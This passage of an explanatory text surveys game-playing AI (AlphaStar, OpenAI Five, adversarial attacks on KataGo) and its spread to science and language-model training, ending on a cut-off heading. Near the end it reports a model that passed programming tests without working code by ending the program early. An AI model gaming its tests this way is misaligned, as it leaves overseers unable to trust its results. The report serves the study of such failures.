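Here the win rate is the agent's own against that opponent, and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. The paper's Methods section leaves p open, but DI-engine, an open-source program for this kind of training, squares the term. With p = 2 and three possible opponents, the sum of the weights is 1.07, and the games divide like this:

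| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Weight | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1² = 0.01 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5² = 0.25 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.9² = 0.81 | 76% |

An agent with a serious weakness will repeatedly face the opponent that exploits it, even if the agent beats almost everyone else. But an agent learns little from an opponent that always wins, so struggling agents weighted opponents by win rate × (1 − win rate), which favours even matches. For the same three opponents, this gives shares of 21%, 58% and 21%.

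### The league

Agents can only train against the opponents available, so DeepMind trained some agents solely to find other agents' weaknesses. It also regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as new opponents. It called the whole population a league.

- Main agents are the ones that eventually play people. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past members of the league, weighted by difficulty, and 15% on old opponents they could no longer beat and agents that had exploited them.
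- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. They don't have to be good against anyone else, and DeepMind reset them to the imitation network after saving each copy, so that they would look for something new.
- League exploiters play against everyone's past versions and look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They had a 25% chance of a reset each time DeepMind saved a copy.

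Each of the three StarCraft races had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, making 12 agents in total. They trained for 44 days, with 16,000 matches running at once for each agent. Training produced almost 900 players, which were frozen copies of the agents.

The exploiters followed the circular pattern that DeepMind had expected. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next in at least 70% of games, that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that involved main agents alone. New main agents mostly beat older ones consistently, so training was making real progress. But the exploiters didn't find every weakness, and a later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reports that exploiters with specific goals were much better at finding them than AlphaStar's.

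### What each part contributed

To find out which parts of AlphaStar mattered, DeepMind trained simpler versions, each with one component changed or removed. These trials used one map and only Protoss games. Their ratings are on a separate scale, where a player that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation network | 1,020 |
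| The same, plus the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategy summaries | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent reached a rating of only 149, well below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game. When training started from the imitation network, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to that network's rating. Most of the gain came from keeping the agent close to human strategies throughout training.

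AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without human games, so this was an important limit on self-play. The trial lasted 10 billion steps, which would take little more than two days at the speed Vinyals and colleagues report, so it doesn't prove that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch. But DeepMind wrote that there was almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

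Other trials tested the choice of opponents. Pure self-play produced a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from mixing self-play with games against weighted past opponents. But when each agent played the past version of itself that was hardest to beat, the self-play agent won an average of 46% of games and the agent trained on the mixture won 71%. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

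### The January matches

DeepMind first showed an earlier version of AlphaStar to the public in a broadcast on 24 January 2019. It revealed that AlphaStar had secretly beaten two professionals the month before, each by five games to none. Dario "TLO" Wünsch had played as Protoss, which was not his usual race, while Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz was a Protoss specialist and ranked higher. All the games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. MaNa then beat a new version live, making the overall score 10–1 to AlphaStar.

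DeepMind claimed in its announcement that the matches against MaNa took place under "professional match conditions" (quoted in Korzekwa, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*), but many StarCraft players disagreed. People see about one screen of the map at a time and have to move the camera to look elsewhere. The ten winning agents could see every visible unit on the map at once, although not the areas hidden from any player.

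Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, told an online audience that the team's main reason for letting the agent play without moving the camera was to save computing power, because games with camera movements contained two to three times as many actions.

The agent that lost to MaNa was the only one that had to control a camera. A reader of the community report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) suggested describing the result as 10–0 without a camera and 0–1 with one. That is fair, but one loss can't show that the camera was the cause. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that the losing agent had also trained for only half as long as those that beat MaNa. MaNa may also have found a weakness that all the agents shared.

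### Was AlphaStar too fast?

The other complaint was about AlphaStar's speed, which StarCraft players measure in actions per minute (APM). Good control in a fight can save a smaller army. DeepMind could point out that AlphaStar had a lower APM than MaNa in their second game. It averaged 180 to his 270, and its fastest five seconds reached a rate of 495, compared with his 615.

Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, examined what each player was doing when its action rate peaked. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when it moved units separately, concentrated their fire and used their special abilities.

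Korzekwa then examined 15 replays of professionals. Their peaks in combat were usually between 200 and 350 APM, and he found no clear case above about 450 after excluding unnecessary clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. Against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times. It also made no misclicks. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but he warned that he was not an expert player and had used his own judgment about which actions belonged to a fight.

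AlphaStar's speed may have been a side effect of imitating human players. Aleksi Pietikäinen, whose critique Boing Boing reported, argued that AlphaStar had learned to click needlessly from the human games it trained on, and that DeepMind had to allow a high action rate to accommodate these clicks. The agent could then use the same allowance for precise attacks. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about DeepMind's reasons.

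DeepMind countered that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions. Packt Hub reported DeepMind's observation that the program switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. That figure slightly weakens the complaint about the camera, but it doesn't measure precision in combat. Some critics objected mainly to how the matches were presented. Young, in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called the program groundbreaking and accepted the match conditions, but objected to claims that made them sound human.

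### New limits and a blind test

After consulting professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher, DeepMind changed the conditions under which AlphaStar played. AlphaStar now had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. The game's own counter may record one of these actions as up to three. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to respond, and it could take longer to react to unexpected events because it decided in advance when to look again.

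From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the European server against people who had agreed to take part. Most didn't know when they were facing it. The server assigned its opponents, and the final agents played 30 games with each race.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
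| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and, after rounding, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. A rating based on 30 games has a margin of error of about 250 points either way by the server's formula, so the ranking of the three agents is less certain than their overall level. Even with a rating 250 points lower, the Zerg agent would have been above 99.5% of players.

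But this was not a victory over the best players in the world. TLO's average rating over his latest 200 games was 6,336, higher than any of AlphaStar's ratings. The test was also designed to measure how well the agents played against a stream of different opponents, not against someone who had studied them.

The new limits resolved much of the complaint about speed. The game also counts "effective" actions, which are meant to exclude needless clicks. AlphaStar averaged slightly more of these than its human opponents (187 a minute to 165 as Protoss, for example), but its fastest bursts were much slower than theirs. The published figures don't separate combat from the rest of the game, a distinction that was Korzekwa's main point about the January matches. In replays from the server that players believed showed AlphaStar, he saw peaks of no more than 380 APM, all outside combat.

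Speed may also have mattered less for learning than critics assumed. In DeepMind's trials, removing the limit on the agent's speed lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because it practiced perfecting fights instead of learning new strategies. Those agents played other programs, though, so the results don't measure how much speed helped against MaNa.

AlphaStar still differed from human players in that it could select units anywhere on the map and received exact information that people have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades. TLO said its control was excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve, though he was not an independent judge, because he had joined the project and was an author of the paper. MaNa also approved of the new limits, but said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

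### OpenAI Five

OpenAI took on Dota 2 at the same time, with much simpler training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with about 159 million weights and a memory of the game so far. A separate copy of the network controlled each of the team's five heroes. All the copies received almost the same information, plus a signal identifying the hero each one controlled.

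The network chose an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a match, typically from between 8,000 and 80,000 options. It trained against its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%, which helped prevent the forgetting described above. Its training used no exploiters or human replays.

OpenAI Five could learn without replays partly because its reward was much more frequent than AlphaStar's. Developers who knew the game assigned values to useful events, such as collecting resources and killing enemy heroes. They then subtracted the opposing team's points from each team's score, so a team couldn't profit from a situation that helped both equally. If one team gained 5 points and the other 3, their rewards were 2 and −2.

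Individual rewards can make heroes compete with their own team. OpenAI's 2018 introduction to the project describes a setting called "team spirit", which blends each hero's reward with the team's average:

reward = (1 − s) × (hero's own reward) + s × (team's average reward)

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the team average is 2. When s, the weight given to the team average, is 0, the hero keeps all 10. When s is 0.5, the hero receives 6 and each teammate receives 1. When s is 1, everyone receives 2, and a hero loses nothing by letting a teammate take the points. OpenAI raised s during training so that heroes would first learn what their own actions achieved and later learn to cooperate.

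Training also had to give weight to rewards that came minutes after an action. Berner and colleagues calculated the agent's time horizon by dividing the length of one step, 0.133 seconds, by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor from the Atari program. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When they trained an already skilled agent further with a horizon of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often.

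### Ten months of practice

OpenAI Five's main training run began in June 2018 and spanned ten months, including about 180 days of actual training. At its peak, it used 1,536 graphics chips to adjust the weights, and each adjustment drew on almost 3 million time steps of play. The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations.

Adding machines sped up training, but less than proportionally. In a smaller test early in training, using eight times as much data for each adjustment made learning only about 2.5 times faster. Learning could also take twice as long when the system used each piece of experience two or three times instead of once.

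Over those ten months, the game and the program kept changing. To avoid starting again each time, the team developed a method they called surgery, which changed the network's structure while keeping its skill. For example, they could add a new input without at first changing any of the network's decisions. They performed surgery more than 20 times, and moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before its most important match.

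After that match, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Because the team already knew what to build, training took only 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the computing power used for the original agent. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the original. The design changes made during the original's training had left it weaker than an agent trained on the final design from the start.

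### The match against OG

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. OpenAI Five was the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. Two games are a small sample, but it also won 99.4% of the games it played when OpenAI opened it to the public a few days later.

The match used a restricted version of Dota 2. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which reduced the number of possible five-hero teams from about 168 million to 6,188. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written code, rather than the network, decided which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivers them.

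Like AlphaStar, OpenAI Five received its information as lists of numbers, but it had no camera limit. It could check everything visible to its team at every step, while people have to click around the map. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, somewhat faster than the typical human time of about 250. Berner and colleagues didn't think these differences greatly affected the comparison with people, but they reported no match that tested this.

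Human players noticed that OpenAI Five moved its heroes around the map more often than people do, and attacked with badly injured heroes when a person would have retreated. It also used powerful abilities readily instead of saving them. OpenAI cautioned that its hand-written reward had probably influenced this style.

The two teams chose different compromises:

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
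| Human games in training | 971,000 replays | None |
| Main reward | Result of the game | Hand-written list of useful events |
| Practice opponents | League with exploiters | Current and older versions of itself |
| Limits on the game | Four of the server's seven maps | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed |
| Strongest human test | Grandmaster rating in 90 blind games | 2–0 against the world champions |

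Vinyals and colleagues pointed to OpenAI Five's restricted heroes and hand-written code as shortcuts that AlphaStar had avoided. Berner and colleagues noted that AlphaStar used human replays to guide similar decisions, such as what to build and when. Both criticisms were accurate, and neither team had shown that an agent could learn a game of this complexity from the final result alone.

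## Does skill learned in games hold against new opponents and in real tasks?

A game program that beats the best human players can still lose to a weak opponent whose style never came up in its training. In 2022 researchers trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest free Go program, and one of the researchers then learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. The methods used to train game programs have nevertheless worked on real tasks, mostly ones with a clear score and a good simulator to practise in. Researchers have used them to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, control the plasma in a fusion experiment and race drones.

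### Training an opponent to beat one program

KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. This training repeatedly searches for ways to beat the current program, so it might leave no easy way to win. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a second program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo.

- The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
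- When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.
- A beginner loses every game to KataGo, so the adversary started against early versions that did no search. It moved on to later versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

The first adversary won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo had trained under gave it no points for an area with enemy stones in it. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained the adversary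 again.

The second adversary won by capturing stones. It beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo made 4,096 visits (simulations in its tree search) per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Training this adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Apart from beating KataGo, it was a poor Go player. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, a rock-paper-scissors pattern that DeepMind had built AlphaStar's league to avoid.

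### A ring of stones

Connected stones in Go are captured together. The adversary got KataGo to surround a small group of enemy stones, so that KataGo's own stones formed a closed ring, and then surrounded the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

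Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the trick from the game records. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

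David Wu, who created KataGo, explained the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about later attempts to fix it. Closed rings are rare in self-play, so the network sees few examples, and what it learns about other groups doesn't carry over well to rings. Rings also vary enormously in their size, the space inside them and the groups around them, and an adversary needs to find only one that KataGo misjudges.

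KataGo had the same problem as the taxi program, on a larger scale. It had played millions of games, but nearly all of them covered a narrow range of situations, like the taxi program's short city rides.

### Defences that lasted until the next attack

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo start 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against one later network that made only 32 visits per move. Wang's team then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

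Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. The first was Wu's, which had received much more training by then. For the second, in each of nine rounds, they trained an adversary to beat the program and then trained the program to beat that adversary. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

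| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's ring positions (network of December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Wu's ring positions (network of May 2024) | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
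| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the repetition rule. He suspects the network learned to ignore the rule because it almost never matters. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

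The transformer also lost to rings, so the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks, and self-play itself is a likelier cause. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small patches, learn a local test of a group's safety that fails on large groups. Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a mixed network that greatly reduced the success of the existing ring adversary, which had averaged 70.44%. But defending against a known adversary is easier than defending against a new one, as Wu's first defence had shown.

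The defences did increase the computing power needed for a successful attack. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. In those rounds, though, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the program could practise against. Tseng and colleagues think that practising against enough attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. People need far fewer examples, because an expert can explain the danger of a ring to a novice.

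KataGo is still strong at ordinary Go. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Many experts had expected him to do worse, and some had thought he might need six stones. The newspaper describes calm, territorial play in the deciding game, which doesn't sound like the ring trick. By contrast, an amateur who knew KataGo's blind spot could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win.

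### Repeatable ways to beat the video-game agents

OpenAI met the same problem early in its work on Dota 2. In August 2017 its first program, which played a one-on-one version of the game, beat several leading professionals. OpenAI then invited players at a tournament to beat it any way they could, and they played more than 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists three kinds of tactic that worked. In one, a player provoked wave after wave of the program's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing him around the map until the program's undefended tower fell.

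When OpenAI Five was ready in 2019, OpenAI said it didn't know whether the new program had similar weaknesses and opened it to the public for four days to find out. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and that 29 of the teams won a total of 42. The often-quoted win rate of 99.4% counts as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, some before the fighting had started. Without those games, OpenAI Five still won about 99%.

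OpenAI Five's losses were not evenly spread. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes one team that won ten games in a row by split-pushing, or attacking buildings in separate parts of the map. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group battles, so a team that avoided them may have taken away its main strength. The weakness was repeatable, but few people could exploit it. GamesBeat reported that only 115 players beat the program in competitive games, and that they were highly ranked on average.

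OpenAI Five could also play alongside human teammates, although it had trained only with copies of itself controlling all five heroes. OpenAI had assumed that playing with humans would need special training.

There is less evidence about AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that their blind test didn't directly measure whether opponents could learn to exploit it over repeated games. They also tested AlphaStar against a held-out set of agents that followed particular human strategies, and it did better against them as its training went on. Wang's team suggested league training like AlphaStar's as a possible remedy for KataGo's weakness, though it would take more computation.

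### Levels the agent has never seen

A program can also meet unfamiliar situations in the game world itself. DeepMind trained and tested its Atari programs on the same games, so a high score could come partly from remembering what happens where. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI separated memory from skill. They wrote CoinRun, a simple game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, and had a computer generate as many levels as they needed.

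Cobbe's team trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 game levels and tested them on new ones. Agents that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. Larger networks and techniques from image recognition, such as dropout and data augmentation, narrowed the gap. In a later study of 16 computer-generated games, the team found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close it, while a person usually understands such a game after a handful.

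Training on more levels doesn't help if they all share the same coincidence. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in a 2022 study, the trained agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level. The agent was still as good at jumping and avoiding monsters, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin. The network that told stars from moons by their position had learned the same kind of shortcut.

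### Problems with an exact simulator

The training methods can still work elsewhere, because a new agent can be trained for each new problem. The difficulty is giving that agent enough realistic practice. This is easiest for problems in mathematics, where a computer can reproduce the rules exactly.

Multiplying two 2 by 2 grids of numbers (matrices) takes eight multiplications by the usual method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 grid of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and then within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for better methods into a one-player game for AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero (*Nature*, 2022). The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers representing the problem. Each move subtracts a pattern corresponding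 to one multiplication, and the player tries to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible.

AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications needed for two 4 by 4 matrices from 49 to 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which computer scientists use for some purposes. For ordinary numbers, it improved on other sizes. For example, it needed 76 multiplications instead of 80 to multiply a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 one. Its new methods were correct but not always the best available. Days later, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from one of its methods for 5 by 5 matrices and used a conventional search to remove another multiplication.

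An agent could also practise directly on the real task in video compression. To make a video file smaller, an encoder decides how much detail to discard from each frame, and keeping more detail in one frame leaves less room for the others. Amol Mandhane and colleagues used MuZero to make these decisions for VP9, a format used by YouTube. There was no opponent, so they scored each attempt as a win or a loss against the agent's own recent results on the same video.

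DeepMind adapted MuZero, its game-playing system, to video compression. "MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression" (2022) reported files that were 6.28% smaller on average at the same quality. DeepMind reported a saving of about 4% once the system was handling part of YouTube's real traffic. The paper's measure of quality compares pixels, so it only approximates what viewers notice.

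### Simulators that are only close

Physical machines never behave exactly like their simulations. The engineers in the next three cases dealt with the difference in different ways.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that holds hot gas, or plasma, in place with magnetic fields. Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, whose tokamak has 19 magnetic coils (*Nature*, 2022). They trained a network in a physics simulator to adjust the coils' voltages, then ran it on the real machine without further training. The network updated the voltages 10,000 times a second and produced several plasma shapes, including two separate droplets at once.

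The simulator was unreliable in some conditions, so the team varied its uncertain settings during training and penalised the agent for entering states that the simulator modelled badly. In a 2023 follow-up, Brendan Tracey and colleagues wrote that conventional controllers were still more accurate in some respects, and that agents took a long time to learn each new task. They improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation. The original experiment showed that an agent could learn to control the plasma, but not that it was already a better choice than a conventional controller for running a tokamak.

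Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel trained a racing drone, Swift, to fly through a course of seven gates using its own camera and motion sensors. They first trained it in simulation, then flew the real drone and recorded where its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They corrected the simulator with those differences and trained Swift further.

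Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, according to a 2023 paper in *Nature*. Its best time for a full race of several laps was half a second faster than the best human time. Four of its ten losses involved a collision with the opponent, and four involved a collision with a gate. Human pilots could continue after a crash if their drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover. Its camera system also depended on the course looking much as it had when the researchers collected their data, so a change in lighting could cause a failure.

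OpenAI had less hope of making its simulator accurate. In 2019 it trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, a task that depends on friction and contact between soft surfaces, which are very hard to model. So OpenAI varied the simulation, and whenever the agent did well enough, the software widened the range of cube sizes, weights, friction and other conditions. The idea was that an agent able to handle thousands of different simulated worlds might also handle the real one.

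OpenAI's system for handling a Rubik's Cube trained for roughly 13,000 years in simulation. It then controlled a real robot hand, which could keep working in a rubber glove or while someone prodded it with a toy giraffe. But it completed only 20% of the hardest scrambles and 60% of those that needed about half as many moves, and the best results used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the positions of its faces. OpenAI's headline, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, was easy to misread, because the achievement was in handling the cube, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

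### Cooling without a simulator

Google's data centres had years of sensor records but no simulator of how pumps, chillers and weather interacted in each building. In 2016 DeepMind trained networks on those records to predict energy use and recommend settings to the operators. It reported a 40% cut in the energy used for cooling. The networks learned from past data by supervised learning rather than from millions of trials, although the project is often cited as an application of AlphaGo's methods.

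In 2018 Google let the system control the cooling directly, with safety limits and operators who could take over. The savings started at 12% and grew as more data came in, averaging about 30%. In 2022 Jerry Luo and colleagues reported savings of 9% and 13% from tests of a reinforcement-learning controller in two commercial buildings. The figures aren't directly comparable with Google's because the buildings and the previous control systems were different, but the smaller ones are a better guide to what an ordinary building could expect. There was no simulator, so every experiment took place in a working building, where a bad setting could overheat equipment or annoy tenants.

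### What AlphaFold took from the games

DeepMind's most important scientific result is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Hassabis presents it as a consequence of AlphaGo, because a program that could search the possibilities on a Go board might do the same in the physical world. His account explains why he pursued AlphaFold better than it explains how the program works.

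John Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded in 2020, by supervised learning on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over several decades and placed in a public archive. It doesn't search through a tree of moves or play against itself. To predict a protein's structure, it compares the protein with related ones from other species, since parts that change together in evolution are often in contact. In a blind test on proteins whose structures were not yet public, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

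One step does resemble self-play. The team had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 other proteins, then used the parts with the highest confidence scores as extra training examples. This helped, but the predictions could only supplement the laboratory data. A Go program can work out who won by applying the rules, but checking a predicted protein structure required an experiment.

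DeepMind mainly carried over its people, its experience with large neural networks and its willingness to work for years toward one measurable goal from games to AlphaFold. Hassabis writes that AlphaFold has since predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins and that more than 3 million researchers have used them. He and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The structures are still predictions, with a confidence score for each part, and some proteins have parts with no fixed shape to predict.

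### Reinforcement learning returns in language models

Language models such as GPT-3 learned mainly by predicting the next word in text, which needs no reward. Reinforcement learning returned at first as a final stage of training. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI had people rank the model's answers, trained a second network to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. This made models more helpful, but the reward was only an estimate of what people like. Leo Gao and colleagues showed the same year that if training optimizes too heavily for such an estimate, the answers' scores keep rising while their real quality starts to fall.

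Rewards are harder to exploit in mathematics and programming, because a computer can compare a final answer with the known one or run a program against a set of tests. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on its first attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

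OpenAI didn't publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in January 2025. To train a model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek had it answer each problem several times and gave each answer a reward, mostly for being correct. It then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempt an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the words of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model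 learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. AlphaStar's training favoured even matches for struggling agents for a similar reason.

R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during a stage of training that gave it no worked solutions to imitate. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, it had already learned from a huge amount of text. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and DeepSeek added written examples when training its public model, R1.

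DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's tree search, but it didn't work well. A text has far more possible continuations than a Go position has moves, and the team couldn't train a value network to judge unfinished reasoning reliably. These models therefore learned by trial and error on a clear reward, as the game programs had, but mostly without the search that had made AlphaGo strong.

DeepMind's AlphaProof kept AlphaGo's use of search, and Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, and software checks every step, much as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal. With another system, AlphaGeometry 2, it reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into the formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Google's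 Gemini reached gold-medal level while working in ordinary language. Hassabis wrote in March 2026 that the latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

Researchers disagree about how much these models learn from the rewards. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. They concluded that training had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year with a longer training run on more varied tasks, after which their model solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts. The length and variety of training therefore seem to matter. Even if Yue's team is right, the practical gain is large, because users usually want one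 good answer, not hundreds to choose from.

Even a reward that can be checked may not measure what the designers want. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model training on programming tasks had found ways to pass the tests without writing working code, for instance by ending the program before the tests could run. The model was rewarded for passing the tests, and like the agent in CoinRun, it learned what its training rewarded.

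### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | What the score measured | Where the practice came from |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Number of multiplications | Exact arithmetic |
| Video compression | File size at a given quality | The real encoder |
| Plasma control | Match to a target shape and current | Physics simulator |
| Drone racing | Progress through the gates | Simulator corrected with flight data |
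| Robot hand | Turns of the cube completed | Many varied simulations |
| Data-centre cooling | Energy used | Sensor records |
| AlphaFold | Match to measured structures | About 170,000 laboratory structures |
| Reasoning models | Correct answers, passed tests | Problems with known answers or tests |

In every case, a computer could calculate the score without human help. Most also had trials that took almost no resources to run, and the exceptions, AlphaFold and the cooling system, had large collections of records instead. The simulator's quality also mattered, but the simulator didn't have to be perfect. Swift's team could measure and correct their simulator's errors, and their drone beat champions. OpenAI could only guess at the errors in its simulated hand, and the real hand failed on most of the hardest scrambles.

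After their work on Dota 2, Berner and colleagues similarly suggested that their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, provided that a computer can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. This is a bold claim about games, but the condition excludes most other tasks, such as running a hospital or a company, because nobody can run that many copies of them.

The applications also had some protection from the kind of failure Wang's team found in KataGo. A mathematician can check a matrix formula before using it, and a proof checker rejects a bad proof. Plasma is difficult to control, but no opponent is searching for the controller's weaknesses. Public language models often lack both protections, because many of their answers can't be checked quickly and some users try hard to make them fail. Tseng and colleagues expected robustness to be even harder to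 achieve in such open-ended uses than in Go, where the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

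## Can software find new discoveries in papers already published?

Software can find connections that published papers imply but never state, and laboratories have confirmed some of them. In the best-known attempt, in 2019, a program that had learned only from scientific abstracts ranked materials by their promise for turning heat into electricity. Researchers later studied many of its top picks, but this is weaker evidence than the attempt's fame suggests, because studying a material doesn't show that it works well.

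### Fish oil and cold fingers

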